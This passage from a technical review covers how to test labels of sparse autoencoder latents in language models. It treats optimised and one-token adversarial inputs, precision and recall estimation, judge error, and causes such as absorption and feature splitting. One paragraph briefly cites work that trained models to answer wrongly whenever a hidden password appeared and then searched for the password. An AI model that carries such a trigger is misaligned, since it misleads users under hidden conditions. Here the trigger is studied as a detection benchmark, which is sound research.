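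They compared the search with prompting GPT-4o to write highly activating text, given Neuronpedia's label and the strongest corpus examples. They also tested two hybrids. One has GPT-4o rewrite the current texts every 50 steps. The other freezes the most activating tokens every 15 steps and has a second language model fill in most of the rest.

| | Beats GPT-4o | Beats corpus examples | Beats plain evolutionary search |
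|---|---|---|---|
| Plain evolutionary search | 97% of latents | 95% | – |
| With GPT-4o rewriting | 99% | 95% | 57% |
| With refilling | 99% | 97% | 60% |

The appendix gives almost identical figures for the 102 Gemma latents alone, so the table may not cover the Llama latents. The comparison may also be a little unfair to GPT-4o. It had a text in the permitted range for only 75 of the Gemma latents, and the lower limit of 3 may exclude some ordinary, predictable prose. But the limits don't explain the whole gap. Without them, GPT-4o's texts averaged 0.68 times the corpus maximum and those from the plain search averaged 3.33. (These ratios are themselves doubtful for some latents, because one corpus example supposedly reached 35 times the corpus maximum.)

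A higher activation doesn't refute a label, and Graham and colleagues don't report how many of the optimised texts fit the labels. Two of their examples come close to being counterexamples. The corpus examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found stronger activations on famous people from the past. Those texts would be activating counterexamples to the label "recent celebrities". Another latent mostly activates on the number 1, but its description on Neuronpedia misled GPT-4o. The search never received that description and found texts that strongly activated the latent.

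Cardoso and colleagues compared optimised texts with explanations of latents. Their method, ADAPT, first extends many short texts with likely next tokens, then mixes gradient-guided replacements with ones to which the model assigns high probability. On 486 latents, it beat Greedy Coordinate Gradient 70% of the time and evolutionary prompt optimisation 79% of the time. For each of 60 latents, three raters then saw an explanation, the strongest corpus examples and three optimised texts, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each text showed the pattern.

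For plain Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the ratings correlated with activation at 0.65, and texts that activated a latent more than any corpus example were overwhelmingly interpretable. A fluency penalty didn't improve the ratings. So even when strongly activating texts are gibberish, they usually contain the pattern the explanation describes. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, and automated labels might do worse. Still, the result is another reason to include the label term, because maximising activation alone will mostly produce texts that match any label describing the strongest examples.

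### Changing one token

A search can also start from a real text and replace or add a single token. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) did this and measured how the active latents changed. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3 8B, with texts from four datasets, including news headlines and film reviews. Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the latents at the last token.

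Li and colleagues measure the effect on the whole set of latents by the overlap between the $k$ most active latents before and after the change. In the main results, for Gemma 2 9B, one well-chosen token reduced the overlap to between 20% and 30%. When they instead tried to match the most active latents of an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. They also tried to switch five individual latents on or off for each text. They succeeded for more than 60% of the chosen latents, and for about 90% when trying to turn them off. They consistently failed to activate the latents with the lowest values, probably because many of them never activate on anything.

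Ordinary synonym swaps had less effect. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the selected latents switched on or off. These latents were hard to switch, because the ones to be turned off were the most active and the ones to be turned on were the least active. Weaker latents may well have changed, since the overlap fell.

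These results show that the set of active latents is fragile, but they don't show that any label is wrong. Li and colleagues assume that a small change to a text makes a small change to its meaning, but one word can change the meaning a lot. In one example, "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", and the overlap with a sports headline rose from 27% to 61%. "Defenses" is also a sports term, so a latent labelled "sport" might activate on it without contradicting its label.

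To check that the model's activations still contained the general subject of each text, they trained simple classifiers to detect one concept per dataset, such as whether a headline was about business. The rate of missed detections rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. But a headline can still be about business after losing the detail that a particular latent's label describes.

Most work on optimised inputs measures the latent but doesn't check whether the changed text fits the label. To show that a one-token change produces a silent counterexample, researchers would need to establish that the label fits both versions of the text, that the latent activates on the original, and that it stays below the threshold on every token of the changed version. A zero at the last token isn't enough if the latent is active earlier in the text. For an activating counterexample, the changed text must not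 fit the label and the latent must activate strongly, whereas Li and colleagues counted any value above zero as activation.

One case study by Li and colleagues comes closer to breaking a label. Neuronpedia lists a latent that activates on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who hurled a radio against a post, changing "several times" to "Mesozoic times" stopped the latent from activating on "hurled". The label "verbs of sudden movement" would still fit that token, since the verb didn't change. But the latent was also active on "radio" and "post" in the original sentence, and Li and colleagues needed a different replacement to stop it from activating on each of those. They don't show that any single replacement deactivates the latent across the whole sentence.

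### Whether nonsense can refute a label

People don't write phrases like "stabbed Mesozoic times", and researchers disagree about whether such texts count as counterexamples. Some hold that a label is only meant to cover ordinary text, because the labelling model was given ordinary passages and the autoencoder was trained on them. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in use and reveal more about how a model works. A strange mixture of tokens may also activate a latent only because the directions of different latents overlap.

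The opposing argument is that a label with no stated limits covers every text. Thompson and colleagues point out that the texts a model receives in use can differ greatly from its training data, sometimes because users intend them to. Anyone who relies on the label for such texts needs to know about strange exceptions. The ratings from Cardoso and colleagues also suggest that gibberish often activates a latent for the expected reason, but the search that produced those texts had no label term. Penalising fit to the label would steer the search towards texts that activate the latent without its usual pattern, and accidental activations could be much more common among them.

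Much of this disagreement disappears if the label states its range, meaning the set of texts it covers. A text outside that range can't refute the label, however strongly it activates the latent. Suppose that the neuron for example-related phrases had the label "the phrase *for example*" and nothing more. Three inputs that activate it would then have different consequences:

| Stated range | "i.e." in a published article | "exmaple" in a forum post | "any percentage omissions, example f.ie." |
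|---|---|---|---|
| Edited English prose | Counterexample | Outside the range | Outside the range |
| Anything people write, including errors | Counterexample | Counterexample | Outside the range |
| Any sequence of tokens | Counterexample | Counterexample | Counterexample |

The same string can therefore refute a broad claim but not a narrower one. Researchers need to set the range, like the activation threshold, before they search.

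A limit on cross-entropy is a convenient but unreliable way to define the range. One text for this neuron ends in "(ie example, if" and has a cross-entropy of 3.81, almost exactly the Pile's average, yet Thompson and colleagues list it among the adversarial ones. A limit of 6 would admit it, and a limit of 9, as in ContextBench, would admit far stranger texts. Cross-entropy does track fluency. In a story-editing task from ContextBench, low cross-entropy had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of 80 texts. Cross-entropy is therefore good enough for sorting candidates, but a person should still look at the ones near the limit.

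It is also hard to judge whether a label applies to a nonsense string. A program can check whether the string contains the word "stop", but there may be no clear answer to whether a jumble of tokens is about brain science. It is best to leave such strings out of the count, as Huang and colleagues did with sentences that had no clear answer.

A string outside the range of text a label is meant to cover can still help find a counterexample. Thompson and colleagues replace each token in turn and measure how far the activation falls, to find the tokens the neuron depends on. A researcher can then put those tokens into an ordinary sentence. If the latent still activates and the label doesn't fit the sentence, the sentence is a counterexample even to a label meant to cover only ordinary prose.

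### Cost and coverage

Optimisation takes much more computation per latent than asking a language model for texts. A run took about 200 seconds on one GPU for Thompson and colleagues and about 80 seconds for Cardoso and colleagues, who used a smaller model. At 80 seconds per latent, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take 15 days. In ContextBench, a step took 1.05 seconds, so three runs of 150 steps would take about eight minutes per latent, or 90 days for a dictionary of that size. A request to GPT-4o for a batch of new texts took about seven seconds. Adding a label term would slow optimisation further, because the judge would have to read the candidates too. A corpus scan also takes a lot of computation, but one scan covers all the latents.

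Optimisation also needs access to the model's weights and has trouble with phrases. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever a password appeared, and then searched for the password. Evolutionary prompt optimisation found a one-word password in 5.1% of cases and never found one of two or three words. They attribute this to the search getting no reward until the whole phrase is present. Phrases that activate a latent may be easier to find, because the latent's value before the threshold can rise as parts of the phrase appear. Even so, token-by-token search could struggle with a latent like the one Ma and colleagues found for "First, I need to", which a language model could easily identify from examples.

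Optimisation helps more with finding activating counterexamples than silent ones. Most texts don't activate a given latent, so the hard part of finding a silent counterexample is writing text that fits the label, which language models do well. An activating counterexample has to activate the latent without the pattern in the label, and gradients can point to tokens that neither the label nor the corpus examples would suggest. With limited computing time, it would make sense to test every label with language-model texts first and save optimisation for important labels that pass. The hybrid methods in ContextBench suggest a way to combine the two, in which gradients find the activating tokens and a language model turns them into readable text, with an added instruction to stay outside the label.

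## What counterexamples say about precision and recall

A single text can refute the claim that a latent activates on all and only the texts that fit its label. It can't show how often the label is wrong, because it came from a search for texts where the label fails.

Suppose a latent has the label "days of the week" and 10,000 passages in a corpus fit it (all numbers here are invented). In 200 of them, the only weekday is an abbreviation such as "Thurs.", and the latent is inactive on 180 of those. It is also inactive on 120 of the other 9,800, so label precision is 97%. A language model is then asked to write texts that fit the label but leave the latent inactive. Abbreviations often work, so the model soon uses them in half of its texts. If its texts behave like the corpus passages, 46% of them will leave the latent inactive. The label's failure rate on the corpus is only 3%, so using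 46% as an estimate would overstate it by a factor of about 15.

The two rates differ only in how they weight different kinds of text. Let $\phi_k$ be the share of fitting texts of kind $k$ that leave the latent silent, $w_k$ the share of that kind among fitting texts in the corpus, and $s_k$ its share among the texts in the search:

$$\text{failure rate in the corpus} = \sum_k w_k \phi_k, \qquad \text{success rate of the search} = \sum_k s_k \phi_k$$

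A researcher who knew all the shares could convert one rate into the other, unless the search never tried some kind of text. That kind has $s_k = 0$, and no reweighting can recover the failures on it.

Counterexamples can still give a lower bound on how often the label fails. Once a search has shown that the latent is often inactive on abbreviations, a program can count the passages in the corpus that contain them. These make up 2% of the passages the label fits, and the latent is inactive on 90% of them, so the label fails on at least 1.8% of the passages it fits.

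### How effort changes the verdict

If each generated text has a probability $p$ of leaving the latent silent, and the texts are independent, the chance of finding at least $m$ silent counterexamples in $n$ tries is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

| Chance that one text leaves the latent silent | At least one in 10 tries | At least three in 10 tries | At least three in 50 tries |
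|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 46% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | 95% | over 99% |

If a label fails on 20% of the generated texts, a rule that rejects labels after three silent counterexamples will usually keep it when the search stops at ten tries and almost always reject it when the search continues to fifty. Even a label that holds for 95% of the texts has nearly an even chance of rejection after fifty tries. A verdict is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries and the success rate per try.

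Ma and colleagues stopped searching once they had three counterexamples of each kind. Their main results give verdicts on latents and no success rate per text, but their figures on rounds allow a rough estimate of that rate. About three-quarters of the latents needed at most two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. If the success rate were the same for every latent and every text, it would have to be at least 36% for each kind. So the counterexamples were probably not rare accidents, but the 36% applies only to texts that Gemini wrote as attempted counterexamples.

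Stopping at a fixed number of successes also inflates the estimated success rate. If a researcher stops at the third silent text and divides three by the number of tries, the estimate averages 26% when the true rate is 20%. For $m$ successes in $n$ tries, dividing $m-1$ by $n-1$ removes this bias when the texts are tested one at a time. It is simpler to fix the number of tries in advance and finish them all.

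### Estimating precision from ordinary text

To estimate a label's precision, a researcher collects naturally occurring texts that fit the label, without regard to whether they activate the latent, and calculates the share that do. Finding these texts is difficult. If a label fits one passage in 200, a judge has to read about 40,000 random passages to find 200 that fit.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes precision as "extremely expensive to evaluate" when GPT-4 does the simulating. It instead measured precision and recall for simpler explanations made of token patterns that a program can match. Labels in ordinary English are still expensive to evaluate. Turner, Jermyn and Batson did so by having Claude rate 160,000 snippets for each latent.

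A cheap filter can reduce the work if the researcher corrects for it afterwards. Suppose that an embedding model flags 10,000 passages out of 1,000,000 as likely to fit some other label. A more careful judge then reads a sample from each group:

| | Passages in corpus | Judged | Fit the label | Fit and activate | Passages each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 200 | 160 | 120 | 50 |
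| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 990 |

Without weights, precision would be 120/162, or 74%. With weights, the fitting passages represent 8,000 + 1,980 = 9,980 passages in the corpus, and the activating ones represent 6,000, so precision is 60%. This estimate is less certain than the number of judgments suggests, because two passages in the second group make up a fifth of the weighted total. If the judge had found four there instead, precision would have been 50%.

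This is a simple form of importance sampling. Researchers sample some inputs more often than they naturally occur, then weight each one by $p(x)/q(x)$, its natural probability divided by its probability of selection. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also titled *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it to test explanations of neurons in image models by estimating the correlation, across a whole dataset, between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept named in the explanation. Having three people rate every image would have cost about $600 per explanation, and a small random sample would often have contained no image of the concept.

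They therefore used a cheap model to estimate how likely each image was to show the concept, and sampled most heavily from images where both this estimate and the neuron's activation were high. This gave the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings. Sampling by activation alone was less efficient but still much better than random sampling. In the final study, two people rated each of 90 images per explanation, at a cost of 72 cents. The expected error in the correlation was 12% to 16%. The method should also work for text, although the saving will depend on how well the cheap model detects the concept.

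### Estimating recall across activation strengths

For label recall, the sample has to come from activating texts of every strength. If band $b$ contains a share $w_b$ of all activating texts, and the label fits a share $r_b$ of the texts in that band, then

$$\text{label recall} = \sum_b w_b\, r_b$$

Suppose that the weekday label fits 95% of the passages with the strongest 2% of activations, but only 40% of the other passages that activate the latent, many of which mention months or dates. Recall is $0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.40 = 0.41$. Testing only the strongest passages would give an estimate of 95%, and testing equal numbers from each group without reweighting the results would give 68%.

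The average needs explicit weights only when the bands hold different numbers of activating examples. Paulo and colleagues used deciles, each with a tenth of the activating examples, so a plain average across them is already weighted correctly. Bands of equal width, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20% of the maximum activation, would need weights because weak activations are usually more common.

The sample should also include more passages from the group that has more weight in the estimate. With 100 passages from each of the two groups in the example, the 95% margin of error for recall is about 9 percentage points, nearly all of it from the weaker group. Moving 80 of the ratings from the strongest passages to the weaker group would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

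It also helps to report results for each activation band, because they show where a label stops being accurate. A single average would not distinguish a label that is slightly wrong at every activation level from one that is accurate only at the highest activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), for example, compares kinds of dictionary in each band and reports that labels for transcoder latents stay more accurate at low activations than labels for sparse autoencoder latents.

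Neither precision nor recall is enough alone to judge a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on dogs and cats. The label "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, though neither label is correct. The paper tests 18 scores by taking a unit's correct label and changing the set of inputs counted as fitting it. One test removes half of these inputs at random, and the other doubles the set by adding random inputs. A good score should fall in both tests. F1 did, but recall did not fall when inputs were added, and precision often did not fall when they were removed.

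The same experiment shows that unweighted sampling can make an otherwise good score less sensitive to the added random inputs. After the researchers added these inputs, the correlation fell for 99.9% of the units when computed on the full data, but for only 60% when computed on 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. They note that oversampling strong activations is acceptable if the estimate corrects for it.

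### When no counterexample turns up

If a researcher tests $n$ random texts that fit a label and all of them activate the latent, the true failure rate $p$ may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 texts, the bound is about 1%. With ten, the number EleutherAI used for its generation score, the exact bound is 26%, so a label that fails a quarter of the time could still get a perfect score, even if the ten texts were a random sample. For activating counterexamples, the same rule bounds the share of activating texts that the label misses, provided the $n$ texts are a random sample of activating texts.

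The rule requires independent draws from the texts that the label is meant to cover, and a search doesn't provide them. A language model might write 50 sentences that all contain "on Monday". None would be a silent counterexample, so the rule would put the failure rate below 6%, but the sentences wouldn't test "Thurs." or "Weds". The rule can also understate the evidence for a label. If the model had tried abbreviations, misspellings and weekdays in song titles without finding a counterexample, that would be better evidence than 50 ordinary passages. There is no general formula for turning either result into a failure rate. Even passages from a corpus can fail to be independent if many come from the same few documents.

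### When the judge is wrong

Mistakes by the judge matter most when few texts fit the label. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid raters had an error rate of about 13% on clear concepts such as lizards. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard and that a neuron activates on exactly those 100. Raters with that error rate would accept 87 of the lizard images and 1,287 of the others. The neuron activates on only 87 of these 1,374 accepted images, so a perfect label would appear to have a precision of 6%.

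Asking several raters helps. Let $\beta$ be the share of images that really show the concept and $\eta$ the error rate. If $m$ raters all accept an image, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are right:

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^m}{\beta(1-\eta)^m + (1-\beta)\,\eta^m}$$

With a prior of $\beta = 0.01$ and a rater error rate of $\eta = 0.13$, the probability that the concept is present is 6% if one rater says yes, 31% if two do and 75% if three do, with no rater disagreeing. Oikarinen and colleagues combined ratings with this rule, but replaced the fixed $\beta$ with the cheap model's estimate for each image. That version matched the accuracy of other ways of combining ratings at about a fifth of the cost.

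The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. A language model that misreads a label once will probably misread it the same way when asked again, so a second opinion should come from a person or a different model. Preferably, the model that wrote the label should not judge it either. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each wrote labels and tested the other's on articles that neither had used to write labels.

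It is also possible to correct the final rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a calibration set to measure how often the judge accepts texts that fit ($q_1$) and rejects texts that don't ($q_0$). If the judge accepts a share $\hat{p}$ of the test texts, the standard correction is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

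For example, if a judge accepts 50% of a latent's activating texts, and calibration gives a $q_1$ of 0.9 and a $q_0$ of 0.8, corrected recall is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. If $q_0$ were 0.75 or 0.85 instead, recall would be 38% or 47%, so the confidence interval has to include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test.

The correction is much less useful for finding the rare silent passages that fit a label. In the lizard example, raters accept 13.74% of all images. Correcting for a 13% error rate gives the true share of 1%, but assuming a 12% error rate would give 2.3%, and assuming 14% would give a negative number. Having people check the accepted texts directly is a safer way to measure label precision.

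Calibration may also fail to transfer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for several models without justification, and adds that when two scores are close, a small remaining bias can reverse their order. A judge calibrated on ordinary passages may also do worse on texts from a search, particularly if the search optimised for the judge's score. The calibration set should therefore include a sample of the search's texts.

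### Positive and negative controls

A negative control pairs a label with the wrong latent. The label should then fail on nearly every text, as it did when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons. If many of the generated texts still activate the latent, the threshold may be too low, or the latent may activate on almost anything.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used units with known labels as positive controls, such as the final neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for one class. They checked whether various scores ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On this test, where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88 and F1 averaged 0.81, but correlation on top-and-random samples reached only 0.66. They caution that final neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units researchers want to understand.

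A researcher could test a counterexample search by replacing the latent with a small program that is active exactly when a passage contains a weekday. Every counterexample to that description would then be a mistake by the model that wrote the text or by the judge. Even a low rate of such mistakes matters in a long search. If 4% of the texts are false silent counterexamples, a search of 50 texts has a 32% chance of producing at least three, even though the label is perfect. A second program that ignores abbreviated weekdays would show whether the search can find a known fault. If the search misses it, finding no fault in a real latent's label is weak evidence that the label is correct.

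### A short reporting form

Six entries are enough for a reader to interpret a search. Here they are for silent counterexamples to the invented weekday label:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Active if any token has a value above zero |
| Range of texts | English news, in passages of 64 tokens |
| Tries | 50 texts by one language model, a number fixed in advance |
| Success rate | 23 of 50 texts left the latent silent (46%) |
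| Judge agreement | Two people who couldn't see the activations accepted 22 of the 23 texts as fitting |
| Estimated prevalence | The latent was silent on 6 of 200 random fitting passages (3%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 6%) |

The people who check the judge should also see some texts that did activate the latent, as in the blind comparison by Tian, Tian and Hu. Otherwise they would know that every text was a supposed failure.

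Activating counterexamples need to be reported separately, because their prevalence is a share of the texts that activate the latent, not of the texts that fit the label. For the weekday label, they are the more serious problem. The label doesn't fit 59% of the passages that activate the latent, while only about 3% of the passages it does fit fail to activate it.

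## Telling a bad label from a bad latent

A counterexample shows that a label and its latent disagree, but not which of them is at fault. The invented latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" has a simple rule, so a better label would fix the problem. Other latents respond to several unrelated patterns or have exceptions that follow no rule, and no short label describes them well. The table lists the main causes and the sign that points to each, roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive within each half:

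| Counterexample | Cause | Sign | Would a new label help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Over-broad label | The silent texts share a property that the activating ones lack | Yes |
| Silent | TopK budget | The latent's score is positive, but other latents outscore it | No |
| Silent | Splitting | Another latent covers a natural part of the concept | Yes |
| Silent | Absorption | A more specific latent is active instead and carries the general concept's direction | Only by listing exceptions |
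| Activating | Several patterns | Strong activations fall into separate groups | Yes, if it lists them |
| Activating | Weak activations with their own pattern | The label fits only the strongest activations | Partly |
| Activating | Interference | Activations are weak, scattered and tied to an unrelated direction | No |
| Activating | The latent is defined by its output | It promotes a coherent set of words | Yes, if it describes the output |

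Before any of these checks, it helps to know whether the latent has a recognisable pattern at all.

### Testing a latent without its label

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests this with a task called intruder detection. A reader sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Markers show the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The reader has to find the intruder without seeing any label, and guessing is right 20% of the time.

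Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents of a small language model. They averaged 64% accuracy overall and 78% on passages from the top tenth of activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do the task at scale.

If readers easily find the intruder but the label still fails, the other passages probably share a visible pattern that the label doesn't describe. If readers do no better than chance, nobody is likely to write a good label from such passages.

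A high score doesn't show that the latent has only one pattern, though. Suppose that a latent responds equally often to cooking terms and to tax law, and that the reader recognises both. With two passages of each kind, or four of one kind, the intruder is the only passage without a partner. With three of one kind and one of the other, two passages have no partner and the reader must guess. Average accuracy is then

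$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

which is better than the human average for real latents.

The task also can't detect silent counterexamples, because the only passage that doesn't activate the latent comes from an unrelated latent. A mathematics latent that doesn't activate on algebra could get a perfect score. The test by Tian, Tian and Hu, in which a language model writes new texts from the latent's examples, can detect some of these counterexamples, but only if the examples include the kind of text on which the latent is silent. A low intruder score is also ambiguous, since a 32-token passage may leave out context that the latent depends on.

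### Why a latent stays silent on fitting text

The simplest cause of a counterexample is a label that is too broad. The latent then activates reliably on new texts that resemble its examples, and the texts that fit the label but don't activate it share some property that the examples lack. A researcher can use this difference to write a narrower label and test it on fresh texts. Testing it on the same texts would prove little, because some property will separate almost any two small groups of texts.

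#### Too many competitors in a TopK autoencoder

Huang, Jiang and colleagues traced the unreliability of rare latents in GPT-2 to the TopK cutoff, which keeps only the highest-scoring latents active. They measured how far each active latent's score was above the cutoff, then checked whether the latent stayed active on a paraphrase. Latents closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. One rare latent ranked last of the 128 active latents, only 0.022 above the cutoff. On a paraphrase, it ranked 155th and was inactive.

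To check for this cause, a researcher can read the latent's encoder score on the text where it was silent. A positive score below the cutoff means the latent would have been active with a larger budget. If the score is zero or negative, the budget isn't the cause, because the ReLU would have set the activation to zero anyway. This distinction matters most with large budgets, where the lowest selected score is often negative. The budget also can't explain silent counterexamples in JumpReLU autoencoders such as those in Gemma Scope, because each of their latents has its own threshold.

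Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. Their method, pairwise rank stabilisation, takes each latent $i$ that is active on a text and adds a penalty if the latent doesn't score well enough on the paraphrase $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_i\big[\gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big]_+$$

Here $a_i(x')$ is the latent's score, $B(x')$ summarises the scores of the eight latents just below the cutoff, and $\gamma$ is the required lead. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, so a latent with a large enough lead adds no penalty.

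On 1,712 pairs of texts not used to design the method, the repair raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5% and hardly changed reconstruction. In earlier tests, a cruder penalty that widened the gap at the cutoff for every text had lowered the share by 15.6 points and quadrupled the reconstruction error. The repair did much less for other models. It raised the share by 1.7 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and lowered it by 0.8 points for Gemma 2 9B.

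These rates may not apply to ordinary tests of labels. Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before running the autoencoder, whereas researchers usually run it on each token separately. Some paraphrases may also have removed the word a latent responds to.

#### Splitting

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example of feature splitting in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". If either latent is labeled "starts with L", there are many counterexamples where the label applies but the latent does not activate, yet each latent has an accurate narrower label.

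Chanin and colleagues detected splits by training a classifier for the concept on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. The score clearly jumped when they added the second latent for the letter L, but stayed roughly constant for N.

#### Absorption

Absorption also involves a second, more specific latent, but it leaves exceptions that nobody would think to put in a label. It happens when one concept always occurs with a more general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder could use one latent for the letter and another for the word, or it could build the letter's direction into the "short" latent, so that the letter latent doesn't fire on that word.

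The sparsity penalty favours using one latent. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. If the activation contains one unit of each, the two possible codes are

$$u + v = 1\cdot u + 1\cdot v = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both reconstruct the activation exactly. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for two latents but only about $1.41\lambda$ for one.

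Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them all. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The latent for the common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer feature was present. A label naming the common feature would predict the latent's activations with perfect recall but only 80% precision, because the latent is inactive in one in five of the feature's occurrences.

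One test on real text used prompts that asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. It also used a probe for each letter, a simple linear classifier trained on the model's activations. Latent 6510 in layer 3 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the S probe classified that word correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

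Latent 1085 also supplied the information about the letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When the researchers set individual latents to zero, latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. It had no significant effect once they removed the probe's direction from its contribution.

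This is strong evidence for one word. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it requires the letter's own latents to be completely silent and a single other latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. It therefore misses cases in which several latents share the letter's direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has copied the information about the letter to a later token.

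Absorption and the TopK effect change in opposite directions as more latents are active at a time. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption when fewer latents were active, while Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that rare latents failed more often when more were active. Comparing dictionaries with different numbers of active latents can therefore suggest which problem is more common, but it can't show which one affects a particular latent.

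Researchers also can't rely on co-activation to find the more specific latent. A common rule treats one latent as the parent of another if the parent is active nearly every time the child is. This rule fails under absorption, because the general latent is inactive when the specific one is active. The rule also produces false matches. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent that is active on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, yet counts as the parent of many others. They therefore also train a probe for the child's concept and require the decoder directions of both latents to align with it.

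### Why a latent activates on text outside its label

A researcher can start by grouping the counterexamples that activate the latent most strongly. If they fall into a few groups with nothing in common, the latent is probably polysemantic, but the label may just be too narrow. For example, if a latent labeled "dogs" also activates on cats, "pets" might be a better label. If so, the latent should also activate on hamsters. If it doesn't, "dogs and cats" is the better label. Since a label can list several concepts, a polysemantic latent is bad only for a researcher who needs each latent to represent one concept.

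#### Weak activations

Weak activations can follow a different pattern from strong ones. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that activates mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also activates weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat".

Paulo and Belrose looked for such differences with another version of their task, in which all five passages activate the latent but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time. If most latents marked a single pattern that is either present or absent, accuracy would have stayed near the 20% expected by chance. But when the four passages activated the latent weakly, accuracy never rose above chance, and it fell to about 13% when the odd one out activated it strongly. This is consistent with strong activations sharing an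 obvious pattern and weak ones varying much more, although the pattern may simply be harder for a model to see in weaker examples.

#### Interference

Some weak activations may have no meaning of their own. Superposition makes the directions of different concepts overlap a little, so an unrelated concept can add to a latent's value. If the concept has a strength of 50 and its direction has a cosine of 0.08 with an encoder direction of length 1, it adds 4, which is enough to activate a latent with a threshold of 3.

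The political words that activate the time latent could be an example of interference, but Cao and colleagues don't trace the cause. One could subtract the direction for politics from the model's activation and check whether the latent stops activating. This test isn't enough by itself, because a latent that genuinely detects politics would also stop activating. Interference is more likely if even the most political passages activate the latent only weakly, and if its other weak activations come from unrelated subjects.

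#### Latents that are easier to describe by their output

A latent's activating texts can look unrelated because what they share is the word that comes next. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that activates mainly on text about business and competition but promotes words about war. Phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war" connect the two. A passage about culture would be an activating counterexample to the label "business competition", but not to "words that often come before *war*".

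Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the words that a latent promotes by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. For 100 latents, they compared a label based on these words (the output label) with a label based on activating texts. They chose latents for which both labels had passed their tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. The output label was more general for 23%, and for another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The labels had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. Two very different labels can therefore both be useful, one for describing what activates the latent and the other for describing its effect.

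In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examine both the input and output sides of a latent without using any text. They compare its encoder weights with the model's input tokens and its decoder weights with the output tokens. By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on thresholds they set by inspection, but tests on the running model support the method. In at least 88% of matched pairs, setting a latent with a coherent group to zero changed the score of its top token more than doing the same to a latent without one.

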